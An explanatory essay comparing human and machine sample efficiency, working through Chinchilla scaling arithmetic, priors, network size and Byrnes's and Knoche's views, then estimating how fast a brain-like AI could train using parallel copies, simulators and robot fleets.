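EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, in either direction, on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard program without these concepts, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA and the median person both won all five levels in under 1,000 moves. DDQN needed 250,000 moves to win the first two levels and never won the rest.

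Priors were only part of EMPA's advantage. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with random moves, it failed badly on many games even though it kept its concepts. The test also suited it unusually well. EMPA received a list of the objects and their positions instead of raw pixels, and its rule books were written in the same language as the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in worlds that match its assumptions less closely. They also leave open where people's concepts come from.

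### What a genome can hold

The size of the genome limits how much of the gap evolution can explain by passing on stored knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters of the DNA code, which takes 2 bits to store, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes at one byte each, nearly 7,000 times as much. The brain's 100 trillion connections outnumber the genome's bits by about 17,000 to one, and only part of the genome concerns the brain. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel concludes that evolution can't have done the equivalent of a model's training and stored the result.

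The argument is sound, but it rules out only stored knowledge. A rule that takes one sentence to state can save a lot of data. Connecting every point of a 100-by-100 image to every point of an equally large layer takes 100 million adjustable numbers, but only nine if every point must use the same 3-by-3 pattern of connections. Dubey's program got its one prior from this kind of wiring rule.

Samuel Knoche's June 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, describes an experiment in which short rules also helped with language. Before showing a network any text, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained it on grid patterns generated by simple random rules. The network had to work out each rule from the pattern so far. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network starting from scratch. Training first on ten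 times as much web text helped less. The gain is modest, but a short program could generate the grid data, and a genome is large enough to hold such a program.

Evolution may also have supplied the goals of learning. A network learns by reducing a measure of error called a loss function. A language model's loss function is simple and measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The researcher Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that evolution's more important discovery was a set of loss functions. On this view, older parts of the brain send the cortex specialised teaching signals, such as pain, curiosity and an interest in other people. Patel thinks this is roughly the best way to see evolution's contribution, and that the equivalent of training still happens within a lifetime.

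*The Trap of the Three Buckets*, a 2026 essay on human learning, makes the good objection that a reward function still needs a learner that can generalise. A child who touches a hot stove feels pain, which marks the event as important, but she has to work out that heat caused the pain before she knows to be careful with irons and candles. The essay also warns that if every drive counts as a reward, the word stops explaining anything.

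Nobody appears to have measured how much data a richer set of rewards would save. Novelty rewards helped Agent57 find points it would otherwise have missed, but it still needed decades of play. Knoche adds that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the human set of rewards, so developers might need a lot of computation to find an equivalent.

### What a bigger network could save

A network's size affects how much it learns from each example, and here there is a formula to test. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted this formula, which researchers call the Chinchilla law after a model that came out of the work:

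L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the dataset were. The second term is the extra loss from too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. A, B, α and β are constants.

The computation needed for training is proportional to N × D. A developer on a fixed budget who makes the network 1% larger must therefore use 1% less data. Making the network 1% larger lowers the size term by about α%, and using 1% less data raises the data term by about β%. At the best split, these changes cancel:

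α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the total loss above E is

(1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Now suppose the developer could make the network infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the loss above E is B/D′^β, where D′ is the new amount of data. Setting the two losses equal gives the saving:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the published constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding had distorted the published constants and that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, give 7.1. A separate fit to another collection of text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023), also gives 7.1.

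Patel rounds the data saving from infinite model size to tenfold and compares it with a gap of thousands to a million. For the 160,000-fold gap in words, infinite size would still leave a factor of about 19,000 to 23,000. A brain-sized model would save less. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times the size of Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model, and the saving is about fourfold with the corrected constants.

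The saving is larger for a model that is too small for the amount of data it is trained on. The corrected formula puts the best split at about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers who want a model that is cheap to run may use 2,000. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, notes that they do this deliberately. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large network could match such a model with about 1/180 of the data.

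Knoche points out that Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or one for every 3,000 connections in the brain. If driving follows a similar law, which is a guess, the size of the car's computer could explain a good part of the thousandfold or greater data gap between Tesla and a teenager. It can't explain much of the gap in language, because DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on almost exactly 20 tokens per parameter.

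### Why the formula may not fit a brain

Hoffmann's formula was fitted to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, trained on at least 5 billion tokens. A person has perhaps 100 trillion connections and hears and reads about 200 million words by age 18. That is 500,000 connections per word, 10 million times the ratio of parameters to tokens that is optimal under the formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the data used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the formula's split of compute between model size and training data, but a brain is far from that split.

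The formula failed most clearly for models with very little data for their size. Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. These models did worse than the formula predicts, which is evidence against the idea that size alone makes people efficient learners. But the cause could be how the models were trained.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this by training networks on only 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a person's first 18 years. With ordinary settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, probably because it memorised the text. The researchers then increased weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling connections towards zero and so discourages memorising, to about 30 times its usual strength. Now the larger networks did better, and the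 loss fitted a new law, with N in billions:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The exponent of 1.02 is three times Hoffmann's 0.34, so loss falls faster with network size than the old formula predicts, but the gains also run out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters the loss is already within 0.04 of its floor, and an infinitely large network would cut the data needed by only a factor of 2.29 compared with the best ordinary recipe.

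Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks lowered the loss floor to 3.17, a 5.17-fold data saving. Five networks that were actually trained achieved a 3.75-fold saving. The ordinary recipe already went through the text several times, so these savings come on top of those from rereading. More elaborate recipes have since reached about 13-fold on 100 million tokens. So a learner designed to save data can beat Chinchilla's figure, but not yet by much.

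The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks that learning from far less data requires a different kind of training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he suggests that brains generalise well because they are enormous relative to the amount of data they learn from. He proposes training networks of several trillion parameters on small, varied, carefully filtered datasets, with very large adjustments after each batch. He expects them to perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise as people do. He calls the proposal speculative, and nobody appears to have published a test at that scale. Kim's largest network had 70,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has connections, so the question remains open.

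Branwen also mentions people who lost half their brain in early childhood and did surprisingly well. These cases don't count against size as an explanation, because a network far too large for its data should lose little when halved.

### The case for an undiscovered algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes makes the strongest case for a better learning algorithm. He describes the human cortex as a roughly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random connections and repeats a unit with about six layers some 100 million times. A small genome specifies it, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet with this same design people learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which it evolved to do. He concludes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence, that language models lack it, and that nobody understands how the cortex works.

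He thinks the algorithm needs little computation as well as little data. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with 1,000 times less computation than developers used for language models in 2022. He bases that guess mainly on his views about what the brain computes, and only in small part on sample efficiency.

*Foom & Doom 1* argues that the failure to find such an algorithm so far doesn't rule it out, because some problems are just hard. It gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproven when Byrnes wrote, despite a long-standing $1 million prize. He adds that many proofs take a lot of work to find but look elegant in hindsight, and thinks the core of intelligence could be like that. He expects language models to be no more than a helpful tool in finding it.

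The existence of the cortex proves that some combination of genome, brain and childhood produces an adult from little data, but not which parts of that combination are responsible. A brain has a particular size, its own rewards and some innate expectations as well as a learning rule, and the proof applies only to all of them together.

Byrnes considers a fairer test than comparing a teenager's driving lessons with a company's whole dataset. A known general-purpose algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that if this produced a competent driver, somebody would have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do now.

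Knoche puts a 60% chance on a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 learning to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He doubts that it would be easy, partly because the resulting network wouldn't fit in a car. Two years of driving round the clock is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice but only about a fifth of the 90,000 hours the teenager has been awake. He grants that some ideas are still missing, especially for continual learning and spatial navigation.

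### The case that nothing exotic is missing

Knoche's essay attributes most of the gap to priors, size and unfair comparisons, and most of the rest to methods that already exist on a small scale. People plan and practise with a world model, while companies mostly train language models on real attempts at tasks. Companies have also had little reason to use less data while new text is cheap.

He doesn't expect a better learning rule to appear. Nearly all neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Brains probably can't do this exactly, and neuroscientists have proposed many alternatives that brains could use. Knoche's and Branwen's essays both point out that in tests these rules have performed worse than backpropagation or at best about as well. Branwen quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,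 who wondered whether GPT-4 has "a much better learning algorithm than us".

That is decent evidence against the particular rules people have proposed, but weak evidence about the one the brain uses, since nobody knows what it is. Knoche's account of the lifetime gap also relies on the large amount of sensory data children take in. Deafblind people are a problem for this account because they reach ordinary intelligence on a tiny fraction of that data. Knoche allows that machines might remain 100 times less sample-efficient than people indefinitely, but argues that they could still take over many jobs.

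Knoche and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether further savings in data will require more computation. Knoche expects that most will, because the learner has to imagine, replay or rewrite what it has seen. Byrnes expects one discovery to reduce the need for both. So far the evidence mostly favours Knoche. EfficientZero V2 simulates thousands of hours of experience to learn from two real hours, and in the second BabyLM Challenge the entrants who used more computation tended to score higher. The training on grid patterns is an exception, since it saved both data and computation.

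### Learning from examples in the prompt

If priors explained the whole gap, a trained model should learn a new skill from as little data as an educated person needs. Patel argues that it doesn't, because nobody needs 100 professors to learn a new programming language, but a model that has already read the internet needs the equivalent. This is the best argument that models lack something other than priors.

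The best reply is that models can learn from little data within a prompt. Knoche notes that a frontier model often picks up an invented notation from one example, and can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once. Branwen cites a model that learned to use an unfamiliar language from a book. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on almost every level. In all these cases, the model's marginal sample efficiency is about as good as a person's or better.

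Without anyone programming it, the ability to learn from a page of examples emerged when an ordinary, data-hungry algorithm trained a network on trillions of tokens. So a good prior and a good algorithm are harder to tell apart than they seem. A slow learning algorithm with enough data can produce a fast learner, and evolution can be described as having done the same.

But a model loses the skills it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone. To make a skill permanent, developers go back to the slow algorithm, which is where Patel's figures come from. The marginal gap is therefore mostly in lasting learning.

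Part of the gap also comes from using data wastefully. Kim and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model more mathematical training after its general training. With a published recipe and 73 billion tokens, the model averaged 39.2% on three sets of maths problems. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion of those tokens scored 40.6% when their predictions were averaged. This used over 17 times less data and no new learning rule, but running eight copies takes eight times as much computation as running one.

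### What is left over

Dividing the 160,000-fold lifetime gap in words by ten for choosing examples and by seven or eight for size leaves a gap of roughly 2,000-fold. If choosing examples reduces the gap by a factor of about 1.6 to 100, the remainder could be as small as 200-fold or as large as 14,000-fold. This calculation assumes that the savings are independent, and they may not be.

A better algorithm can't account for all of that remainder, because part of it comes from innate priors, richer rewards, what children learn about words by seeing what they refer to, and the breadth of frontier models, which know far more subjects than any adult. EMPA's concepts and planning together accounted for a factor of 100 or more on most of its games. If innate concepts accounted for even a factor of 10 in ordinary life, a factor of about 200 would remain for everything else.

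A factor of 2,000 in data may also be less impressive than it sounds. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving the data term in the loss takes 6.7 times as much data, so a learner that got this term 16 times lower from the same text would need 2,000 times less data to reach a given value of it. BabyLM entrants reduced their data needs by even more than that, though only for a narrow set of skills.

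### Telling the accounts apart

Each account predicts something that the others don't, and some of the tests are affordable.

| If the main cause is | Researchers should find that |
|---|---|
| Priors | People lose nearly all their lead over machines in a game where none of their knowledge helps |
| Size | A network with trillions of parameters needs hundreds of times less text than Kim's networks, given the right training |
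| Known methods plus more computation | Data needs keep falling as learners spend more computation on each example |
| An undiscovered algorithm | Known methods stall well short of people, and then a new rule cuts data and computation together |

Testing the role of priors would require people and programs to play the same disguised game, with the same controls and number of moves. Dubey's program played a smaller game than the people did, and today's programs learn much faster than it did. Reversing gravity and scrambling the keys would matter as much as redrawing the objects, because Dubey's players kept their priors about gravity and the controls.

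Network size is the most expensive explanation to test, but a cheaper test would extend Kim's curve from 1.4 billion to 100 billion parameters on the same 200 million tokens. Kim's law predicts almost no further gain from a single network. A large gain would mean that the law, like Hoffmann's before it, described one way of training, not a limit on learning.

The clearest test of Byrnes's view is whether learning lasts. For example, a model could read the manual for a new tool once and use the tool a month later without the manual. If developers can achieve this with replay and practice in a world model, however much computation it takes, then models lacked only methods that developers already know about. If models still need hundreds of examples to retain what they can pick up from one, then priors and size can't explain the gap, because these models will have had both.

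## Could a brain-like AI learn faster than real time?

A person takes about 20 years to become an educated adult. Suppose researchers found the learning algorithm that Byrnes believes is missing and used it to build a brain-like AI, which learns on the same principles as the human brain. It would need far less data than a language model, but gathering some of that data might take it as long as it takes a child. If the AI had to live through every experience at a child's pace, training it would take about 20 years, however fast its computer was.

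Wall-clock time is time in the outside world. Subjective time is the amount of experience a learner has had, measured by how long a human would take to have it. An AI that gets through 20 subjective years in one wall-clock year learns at 20 times real time.

### What a faster computer can speed up

A faster computer would shorten only some parts of an AI's upbringing. Extra copies of the AI, each having its own experiences, might help with the rest.

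| Part of an upbringing | Does a faster computer help? | Do more copies help? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes | Yes |
| Watching recorded video | Yes | Yes |
| Replaying past experience | Yes | Yes |
| Acting in a simulated world | Yes, if the simulation is accurate | Yes |
| Handling real objects | No | Yes, if each copy has a body |
| Talking with people | No | Yes, if each copy has someone to talk to |
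| Waiting to see how things turn out | No | Only for events that don't depend on one another |

A brain-like AI would read far faster than a person. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that hardware with the brain's computing capacity could run a leading language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. At that rate, one pass over the 200 million words a person meets by age 18 would take between 6 hours and 2.3 days. Learning from the words takes a few times as much computation as reading them, so it would still take days.

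A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table to the floor, whether a person or an AI is watching. A hundred robots could drop a hundred cups in that time, but this helps only if everything they learn is combined in one learner.

Let f be the share of the 20 years that has to happen in the physical world, p the number of copies that can gather physical experience at once and merge what they learn, and s the speed-up on everything else. The training time is then

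T = 20 × [f/p + (1 − f)/s] years

With s = 500 and no physical experience, training takes 20/500 of a year, or about 15 days. If 1% of the upbringing has to be physical and only one copy can gather it, that 1% takes 73 days, and the total is about three months. If 5% has to be physical, training takes about a year. The table gives more cases with s = 500.

| Physical share | 1 copy | 10 merged copies | 100 merged copies |
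|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| 1% | 88 days | 22 days | 15 days |
| 5% | 379 days | 50 days | 18 days |
| 20% | 4 years | 158 days | 26 days |

This is a form of Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. With one copy and a 5% physical share, an infinitely fast computer would save only two weeks of the 379 days.

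Nobody has measured f, but we can convert it into hours. Twenty years contain about 110,000 waking hours, at 15 a day, so 1% is 1,100 hours and 5% is 5,500. The infants in Adolph's study would have spent about 1,270 hours walking between the ages of 12 and 19 months, so a physical share of 1% wouldn't cover learning to walk. Because a robot doesn't sleep, it could fit 5,500 hours into seven and a half months. The formula gives a year because it counts a child's nights as well as days.

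### Byrnes's estimates

Byrnes first estimated the training time in 2021, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He started from a median estimate by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. A 30-year upbringing lasts about 950 million seconds, so simulating it would take roughly 10²⁴ operations. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ operations in 14 days of training. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, which is about 80 times faster than real time.

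This calculation depends on which AlphaStar run one uses. DeepMind's published paper, as Knoche reads it, describes 44 days of training. If that run used about as much computation, the same scaling gives 440 days and a speed-up of only 25. The 14-day figure may belong to an earlier version of the program.

By 2025 Byrnes expected training to go faster. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guessed that going from random connections to the level of an adult would take "maybe a couple weeks". In a footnote, he explained that he assumed a speed-up of 100-fold or more from running faster, working in parallel and avoiding the inefficiency of human childhood.

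Fitting 20 years, or 7,305 days, into 14 days takes a speed-up of about 520. At 100 times real time, the 20 years would take 73 days.

The two numbers are consistent only if the AI needs much less than 20 years of experience. In 2021 Byrnes pointed out that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, although they haven't spent every minute learning efficiently. Fitting 15 years into two weeks would take a speed-up of 390, or about 240 if sleep is left out. If half of the remaining hours taught nothing useful, 120 would be enough. Each of these reductions is plausible alone, but the two-week estimate needs all of them, or a speed-up well above 100.

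Training a brain-like AI in two weeks would also take more computing power than Byrnes's minimum, a single gaming graphics card, which he thinks might do it in "many months". He expects researchers to use at least ten H100s, a powerful chip for data centres. If "many months" means ten, two weeks is about 22 times faster, so each of the ten chips would have to do the work of about two gaming cards, with nothing lost in splitting the job. He adds that researchers would speed up the algorithm before a long run, because nobody would spend a year on training that a few months of engineering could shorten. That is a good argument about computation, but better engineering can't speed up physical events such as a cup falling.

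Both estimates in effect set f close to zero. In 2021 Byrnes considered the opposite case, an AI that could learn only by controlling a real robot for tens of thousands of hours, one after another, while it handled objects and chatted with people. Running day and night, the robot would need 2.3 years to complete 20,000 hours and 5.7 years to complete 50,000. Byrnes thought this case highly unlikely. He expected programmers to train the AI on videos, books and virtual worlds, and to add a little real-world handling at the very end. He noted in support that people, after a lifetime in the real world, quickly learn to get around in virtual reality.

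The comparison with virtual reality is weaker than it looks. People who put on a headset move from a complicated world to a simplified one built to suit them. An AI trained in simulation would move from a simplified world to the real one, where it would meet things its simulator had left out, such as wet cups and sticking drawers. Byrnes has a stronger case for reasoning and language, since severely paralysed children reach ordinary scores on both. For those abilities, f could be well under 1%.

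### How fast can one copy run?

The figure of 500 for s is also open to dispute. Byrnes argued in general terms in 2021 that silicon chips switch about 10 million times faster than neurons. Chips may be much worse than the brain at doing many things at once, but even if they were 100,000 times worse, a simulated brain would still run 100 times faster than a real one.

He also addressed a worry about communication. AI Impacts, a research group, had compared brains with supercomputers by how many messages each passes between its parts every second, and estimated 18 to 640 trillion for the brain. The fastest supercomputer reached 24 trillion in 2014 and about 100 trillion in 2021, which suggested that a simulated brain would run in real time at best.

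Byrnes replied that most of a brain's messages don't travel far. If 400 chips split the simulation of a brain, each one simulates a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most connections stay inside one cube. Only the long fibres, and the short ones that cross a boundary, need to send messages between chips. He estimated 8 to 160 billion of those messages a second, more than a thousand times fewer than the headline figure. He warned that he was no expert in parallel computing, but his reasoning seems sound, and it removes the most obvious reason to expect computing to limit a brain-like AI to real time.

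*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that comparing switching speeds is misleading. By its estimates, the brain and an H100 do about the same number of operations a second. It concludes that today's models don't think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they are far better at doing many things at once.

Today's chips are better suited to running many copies of an AI than to running one copy very fast. A chip spends much of its time fetching a network's connections from memory, and once it has fetched a connection, it can use it for a hundred copies with little more work than for one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming card is enough to run a human-level AI. If so, a hundred such cards could run a hundred AIs, but they could run one AI a hundred times faster only if they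 could split up its thinking without constantly waiting for one another.

So s may depend on whether copies can merge what they learn. If one copy runs at only 10 times real time and copies can't merge, 20 years of pure reading and simulation take two years, or 2.9 years if 5% of the experience is physical. Reaching s = 500 would require combining the experience of 50 copies without loss.

### Can ten copies become one learner?

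A commenter on Byrnes's 2021 post objected that a brain-like AI could learn quickly without running faster, just as AlphaZero had learned in a few hours by playing hundreds or thousands of games in parallel at an ordinary pace. Byrnes turned the objection into what he called the parallel-experiences question. Suppose ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old spend an hour doing different things, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking show or building a sandcastle in virtual reality. Can the ten then become one model that has learned everything at least as well as if it had done the ten things in a row?

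Byrnes thought a machine learning engineer would say yes, because engineers do this every day, and a biologist would say no, because brains didn't evolve to do it. His own view was in between. He had assumed the biologist's answer when he estimated 140 days, so that all the speed came from running one life faster. He therefore edited the post to say that training might be quicker.

The commenter replied that biology provides no evidence here. No animal can split into copies and merge again, so evolution could never have used the ability even if brains had it. That seems right, but the question remains open because a brain-like algorithm might still merge badly.

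The tiny network that predicts whether an animal flies shows how merging what separate copies learn could go wrong. It adds one number if the animal is a bird and another if it is a penguin. Suppose two copies start with both numbers at 0. One sees a robin, wrongly predicts 0 and raises the bird number to 1. The other sees a penguin, correctly predicts 0 and changes nothing. Adding up the changes gives 1 and 0, so the merged network predicts that penguins fly. A single learner that saw the robin and then the penguin would have expected the penguin to fly and learned from the mistake.

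Frequent merging repairs this. If the copies split again with the new numbers and go over the same two animals, the penguin surprises the second copy, which changes the numbers to 0.5 and −0.5. After more rounds of splitting and merging, the numbers settle at 1 and −1, just as they did with replay. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic, provided that the copies merge and split "frequently enough" and have sufficiently different things to learn.

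Copies could also share recordings instead of changes to their connections. One learner would store and replay the experience of all ten, which avoids merging ten brains. People learn less from examples that someone else chose, because the examples test the other person's hypothesis. That problem should be smaller for copies, since they still hold nearly the same hypotheses an hour after splitting. It would grow as they diverged, which is another reason to merge often.

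### When more copies stop helping

Machine learning researchers can measure how much parallel experience a network can use. For each example in a batch, training estimates which changes to the network's connections would reduce its error. It then averages these estimates and makes the change. Suppose the ideal change to one connection is 1, and estimates from single examples are scattered around 1 with a standard deviation of 10. An estimate from one example is almost pure noise. Averaging 100 examples reduces the standard deviation to 10/√100 = 1, which is still as large as the change itself. Averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.1, so more examples would hardly improve the estimate.

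The turning point is the gradient noise scale, which McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined in its simplest form as

noise scale = (scatter of single examples)² / (ideal change)²

with both quantities summed over all the connections. In the example it is 10²/1² = 100. They then derived how much a step improves the network when the batch contains B examples:

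improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + noise scale/B)

With a noise scale of 100, a batch of 10 examples gives 9% of the largest possible improvement per step, a batch of 100 gives 50%, a batch of 1,000 gives 91% and a batch of 10,000 gives 99%. Going from 10 examples to 100 makes each step more than five times as useful, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 makes it about 9% more useful.

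Parallel experience uses up data. If S is the number of steps a network takes and E the number of examples it sees, then

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and E_min are the fewest steps and examples that could reach the same skill. A network trained at the noise scale needs twice the minimum of each. Getting within 10% of the fewest steps takes 11 times the minimum data. The commenter on Byrnes's post gave an example of how far this can go. An image-recognition network that normally learned in 117,000 steps needed only 3,000 when every step used the whole training set, or 39 times fewer.

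McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten. The noise scale was larger for harder tasks. Programs that recognise photographs can use batches of tens of thousands, while OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 used batches of more than a million moments of play, from tens of thousands of games running at once. The noise scale also rose during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured a related quantity, the critical batch size beyond which bigger batches stop being worthwhile, and found that it also rose during the training of a billion-parameter language model.

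If a brain-like AI followed the same pattern, copies learning in parallel would help it least at the start. A few might supply all the experience it could use in infancy, while thousands might be useful by adolescence. The work would also be easier to divide later, because later learning covers more separate subjects and each copy could take one.

But these results come from networks that average over many examples and learn little from each. People often learn a lot from a single experience. If a learning rule gets most of the lesson from one example, there is little noise left for similar examples to average out. Ten copies of an AI that each burned a hand on a stove would together know little more than one copy. So a more sample-efficient learner probably gains less from copies that repeat the same kind of experience, though it could still gain from copies that do different things.

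### Lessons that have to come in order

Parallel copies are also less useful when each lesson depends on the one before, so ten copies couldn't get through ten years of school by taking one year each. Byrnes's example is mathematics, where people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before graduate-level abstract algebra.

The threshold problem shows how much less efficient parallel copies are when a learner chooses its own examples. One learner can find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 in ten questions, because it uses each answer to choose the next question. Ten copies asking at once can divide the range into 11 parts, but they cannot use each other's answers until the round is over. They need three rounds, since 11³ = 1,331, so they finish in about a third of the time but use 30 questions instead of ten. Finishing in a single round takes 999 copies.

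So p in the formula should be the number of copies the merged experience is worth, which can be much smaller than the number of robots. Suppose 5% of the upbringing has to be physical, s is 500 and 25 robots share the work. If their experience merges perfectly, training takes about four weeks. If it merges as badly as in the threshold problem, where 25 copies also need three rounds, p is only 3.3 and training takes about four months. Both are much shorter than the year one robot would need.

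Byrnes later agreed with the commenter that parallel experience would be useful, but he didn't know whether it could cut a 30-year upbringing to 15 years, five or two. The answer depends on the length of the longest chain of lessons that must be learned in order, and nobody knows that length for a human childhood.

### AlphaStar's 13,300 years

AlphaStar is the most extreme example of learning in parallel. It began with 971,000 recorded human games, about 18 years of play, and then played against copies of itself. DeepMind's paper doesn't give the total, but Knoche worked it out from the paper's other figures. Twelve learners each took in about 25,000 new moments a second, and each moment covered about 0.37 seconds of play:

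12 × 25,000 × 0.369 seconds ≈ 110,700 seconds of play per second

Over 44 days that comes to about 13,300 years, so AlphaStar gathered experience roughly 110,000 times faster than real time. That is about 1,400 times Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like AI. If a learner as efficient as a person could have used all of this experience, it would have gone through a year of play in about five minutes.

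AlphaStar learned far more slowly than that. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 44 days. Knoche says a person can become competitive in well under a year. If a year of human play is a fair comparison, AlphaStar learned about 8 times faster than a person in calendar time. If Grandmaster takes a talented player three years, it learned about 25 times faster. The rest of its 110,000-fold advantage in experience made up for how little it learned from each game.

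This is a reason not to assume that a learner could fully combine AlphaStar's parallelism with a brain's data efficiency. AlphaStar could use a huge number of parallel games partly because it learned so little from each one. A brain-like AI would need far fewer games, but it would probably have to play more of them in sequence. Its speed could still be far above 25, but no one has such a learner to measure.

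### How far simulators have come

Between 2021 and 2026, simulators improved enough to support part of Byrnes's prediction. EfficientZero V2 did most of its practice in a learned world model, and Dreamer 4 did all of its practice in one. Dreamer 4 got most of the benefit of recorded key presses when 100 hours of its video, or 4% of the total, included them. If a brain-like AI needed physical experience only to connect its own actions with what it had watched, and needed it for the same share of its training, f would be 4% and training with one copy would take about ten months.

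Minecraft is an easy place to test this because its physics is simple and its cubes always behave the same way. The 4% figure could be too high or too low for a kitchen.

Speed is a problem for learned simulators too. On one high-end chip, Dreamer 4's learned simulator of Minecraft runs only slightly faster than the game. Producing experience at 500 times real time would therefore take about 480 chips, each simulating a different life, and the learner would again have to merge what happened in all of them. Simulators whose rules a programmer writes can be much faster when the rules are simple. Learned simulators could also become faster, since chips improve and a brain-like AI might not need to simulate every pixel.

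Developers have also begun to train AI systems with simulated people, and Knoche lists three examples. AMIE, Google DeepMind's medical chatbot, practised consultations with itself. The Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model partly on tasks set by simulated users, and Salesforce's APIGen-MT does something similar. An AI could hold such conversations as fast as its computer allowed. But a simulated user only behaves in ways that its own model has learned, so an AI brought up by one would learn about people only what that model had learned.

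Each of these simulators covers a narrow range of situations. In June 2026, Knoche judged that nobody had shown a world model general enough to train a language model across everything it does. Companies have mostly chosen tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can run the real task and easily check the answer, so they need no separate simulator.

### Learning from fleets and from released copies

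Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of many robots supplying experience to one learner. Each car records what it encounters, the company trains a single network on the recordings, and every car then gets the updated network. Because the cars share data, the company doesn't have to merge separate networks. Tesla builds its simulator from its customers' driving videos. Waymo derived its latest simulator from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates worlds a user can move around in. Waymo's simulator produces the camera images and laser readings that a real car's sensors would record.

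Fleets gather experience quickly. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, at 20 miles an hour, are 10 million hours of driving, or more than 1,100 years. A thousand cars driving day and night at that speed would cover the distance in 14 months. For a learner that needs as much real experience as Waymo's, the number of vehicles matters more than the speed of the computer. For a learner that needs only 20 hours, as a teenager does, a thousand cars would be far too many, since each would drive for little more than a minute. No fleet could combine such short drives well enough to match the teenager, who needs time to notice a mistake and try again.

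A fleet could be even larger if copies kept learning after release. A million copies each working for one hour would gather 114 years of experience. Today's copies mostly can't keep learning, because companies freeze a model's connections before releasing it. *Foom & Doom 1* lists cloning, and merging the changes in clones' connections, among the advantages a brain-like AI would have over people.

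Researchers have made some progress towards models that learn while people use them. Knoche describes a 2025 method by Tandon and colleagues in which a network adjusts its connections as it reads a text. Training prepares it to do this well, and the effect resembles learning from examples in the prompt. He expects lasting learning in messier areas to need something like this, a world model, and a lot of computation for each real event. Neither he nor Byrnes describes a system that combines lasting changes from many released copies into one model. Such a system would be the most direct test of the parallel-experiences question.

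An AI that keeps learning after release can also leave some things out of the 20 years. Byrnes doesn't expect a newly trained AI to know everything. To learn an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency, it would spend a day reading and trying out code, which for it would be months or years. An AI could do its reading and reasoning in training, then learn to use its hands on the job. The time T would then be short for office work and longer for plumbing.

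### What still needs the real world

Learning to control a particular body takes the most physical experience. A robot has to learn how its own motors respond, and adjust when a gripper wears out or an engineer replaces it. *Foom & Doom 1* points out that a person who takes control of an unfamiliar remote-operated robot gets much better within a few hours, but that person has already spent decades moving things about. For an AI with no such history, the infants' 1,270 hours of walking are a better guide. One robot running continuously would accumulate that many hours in only 53 days, and a simulator could supply some of them.

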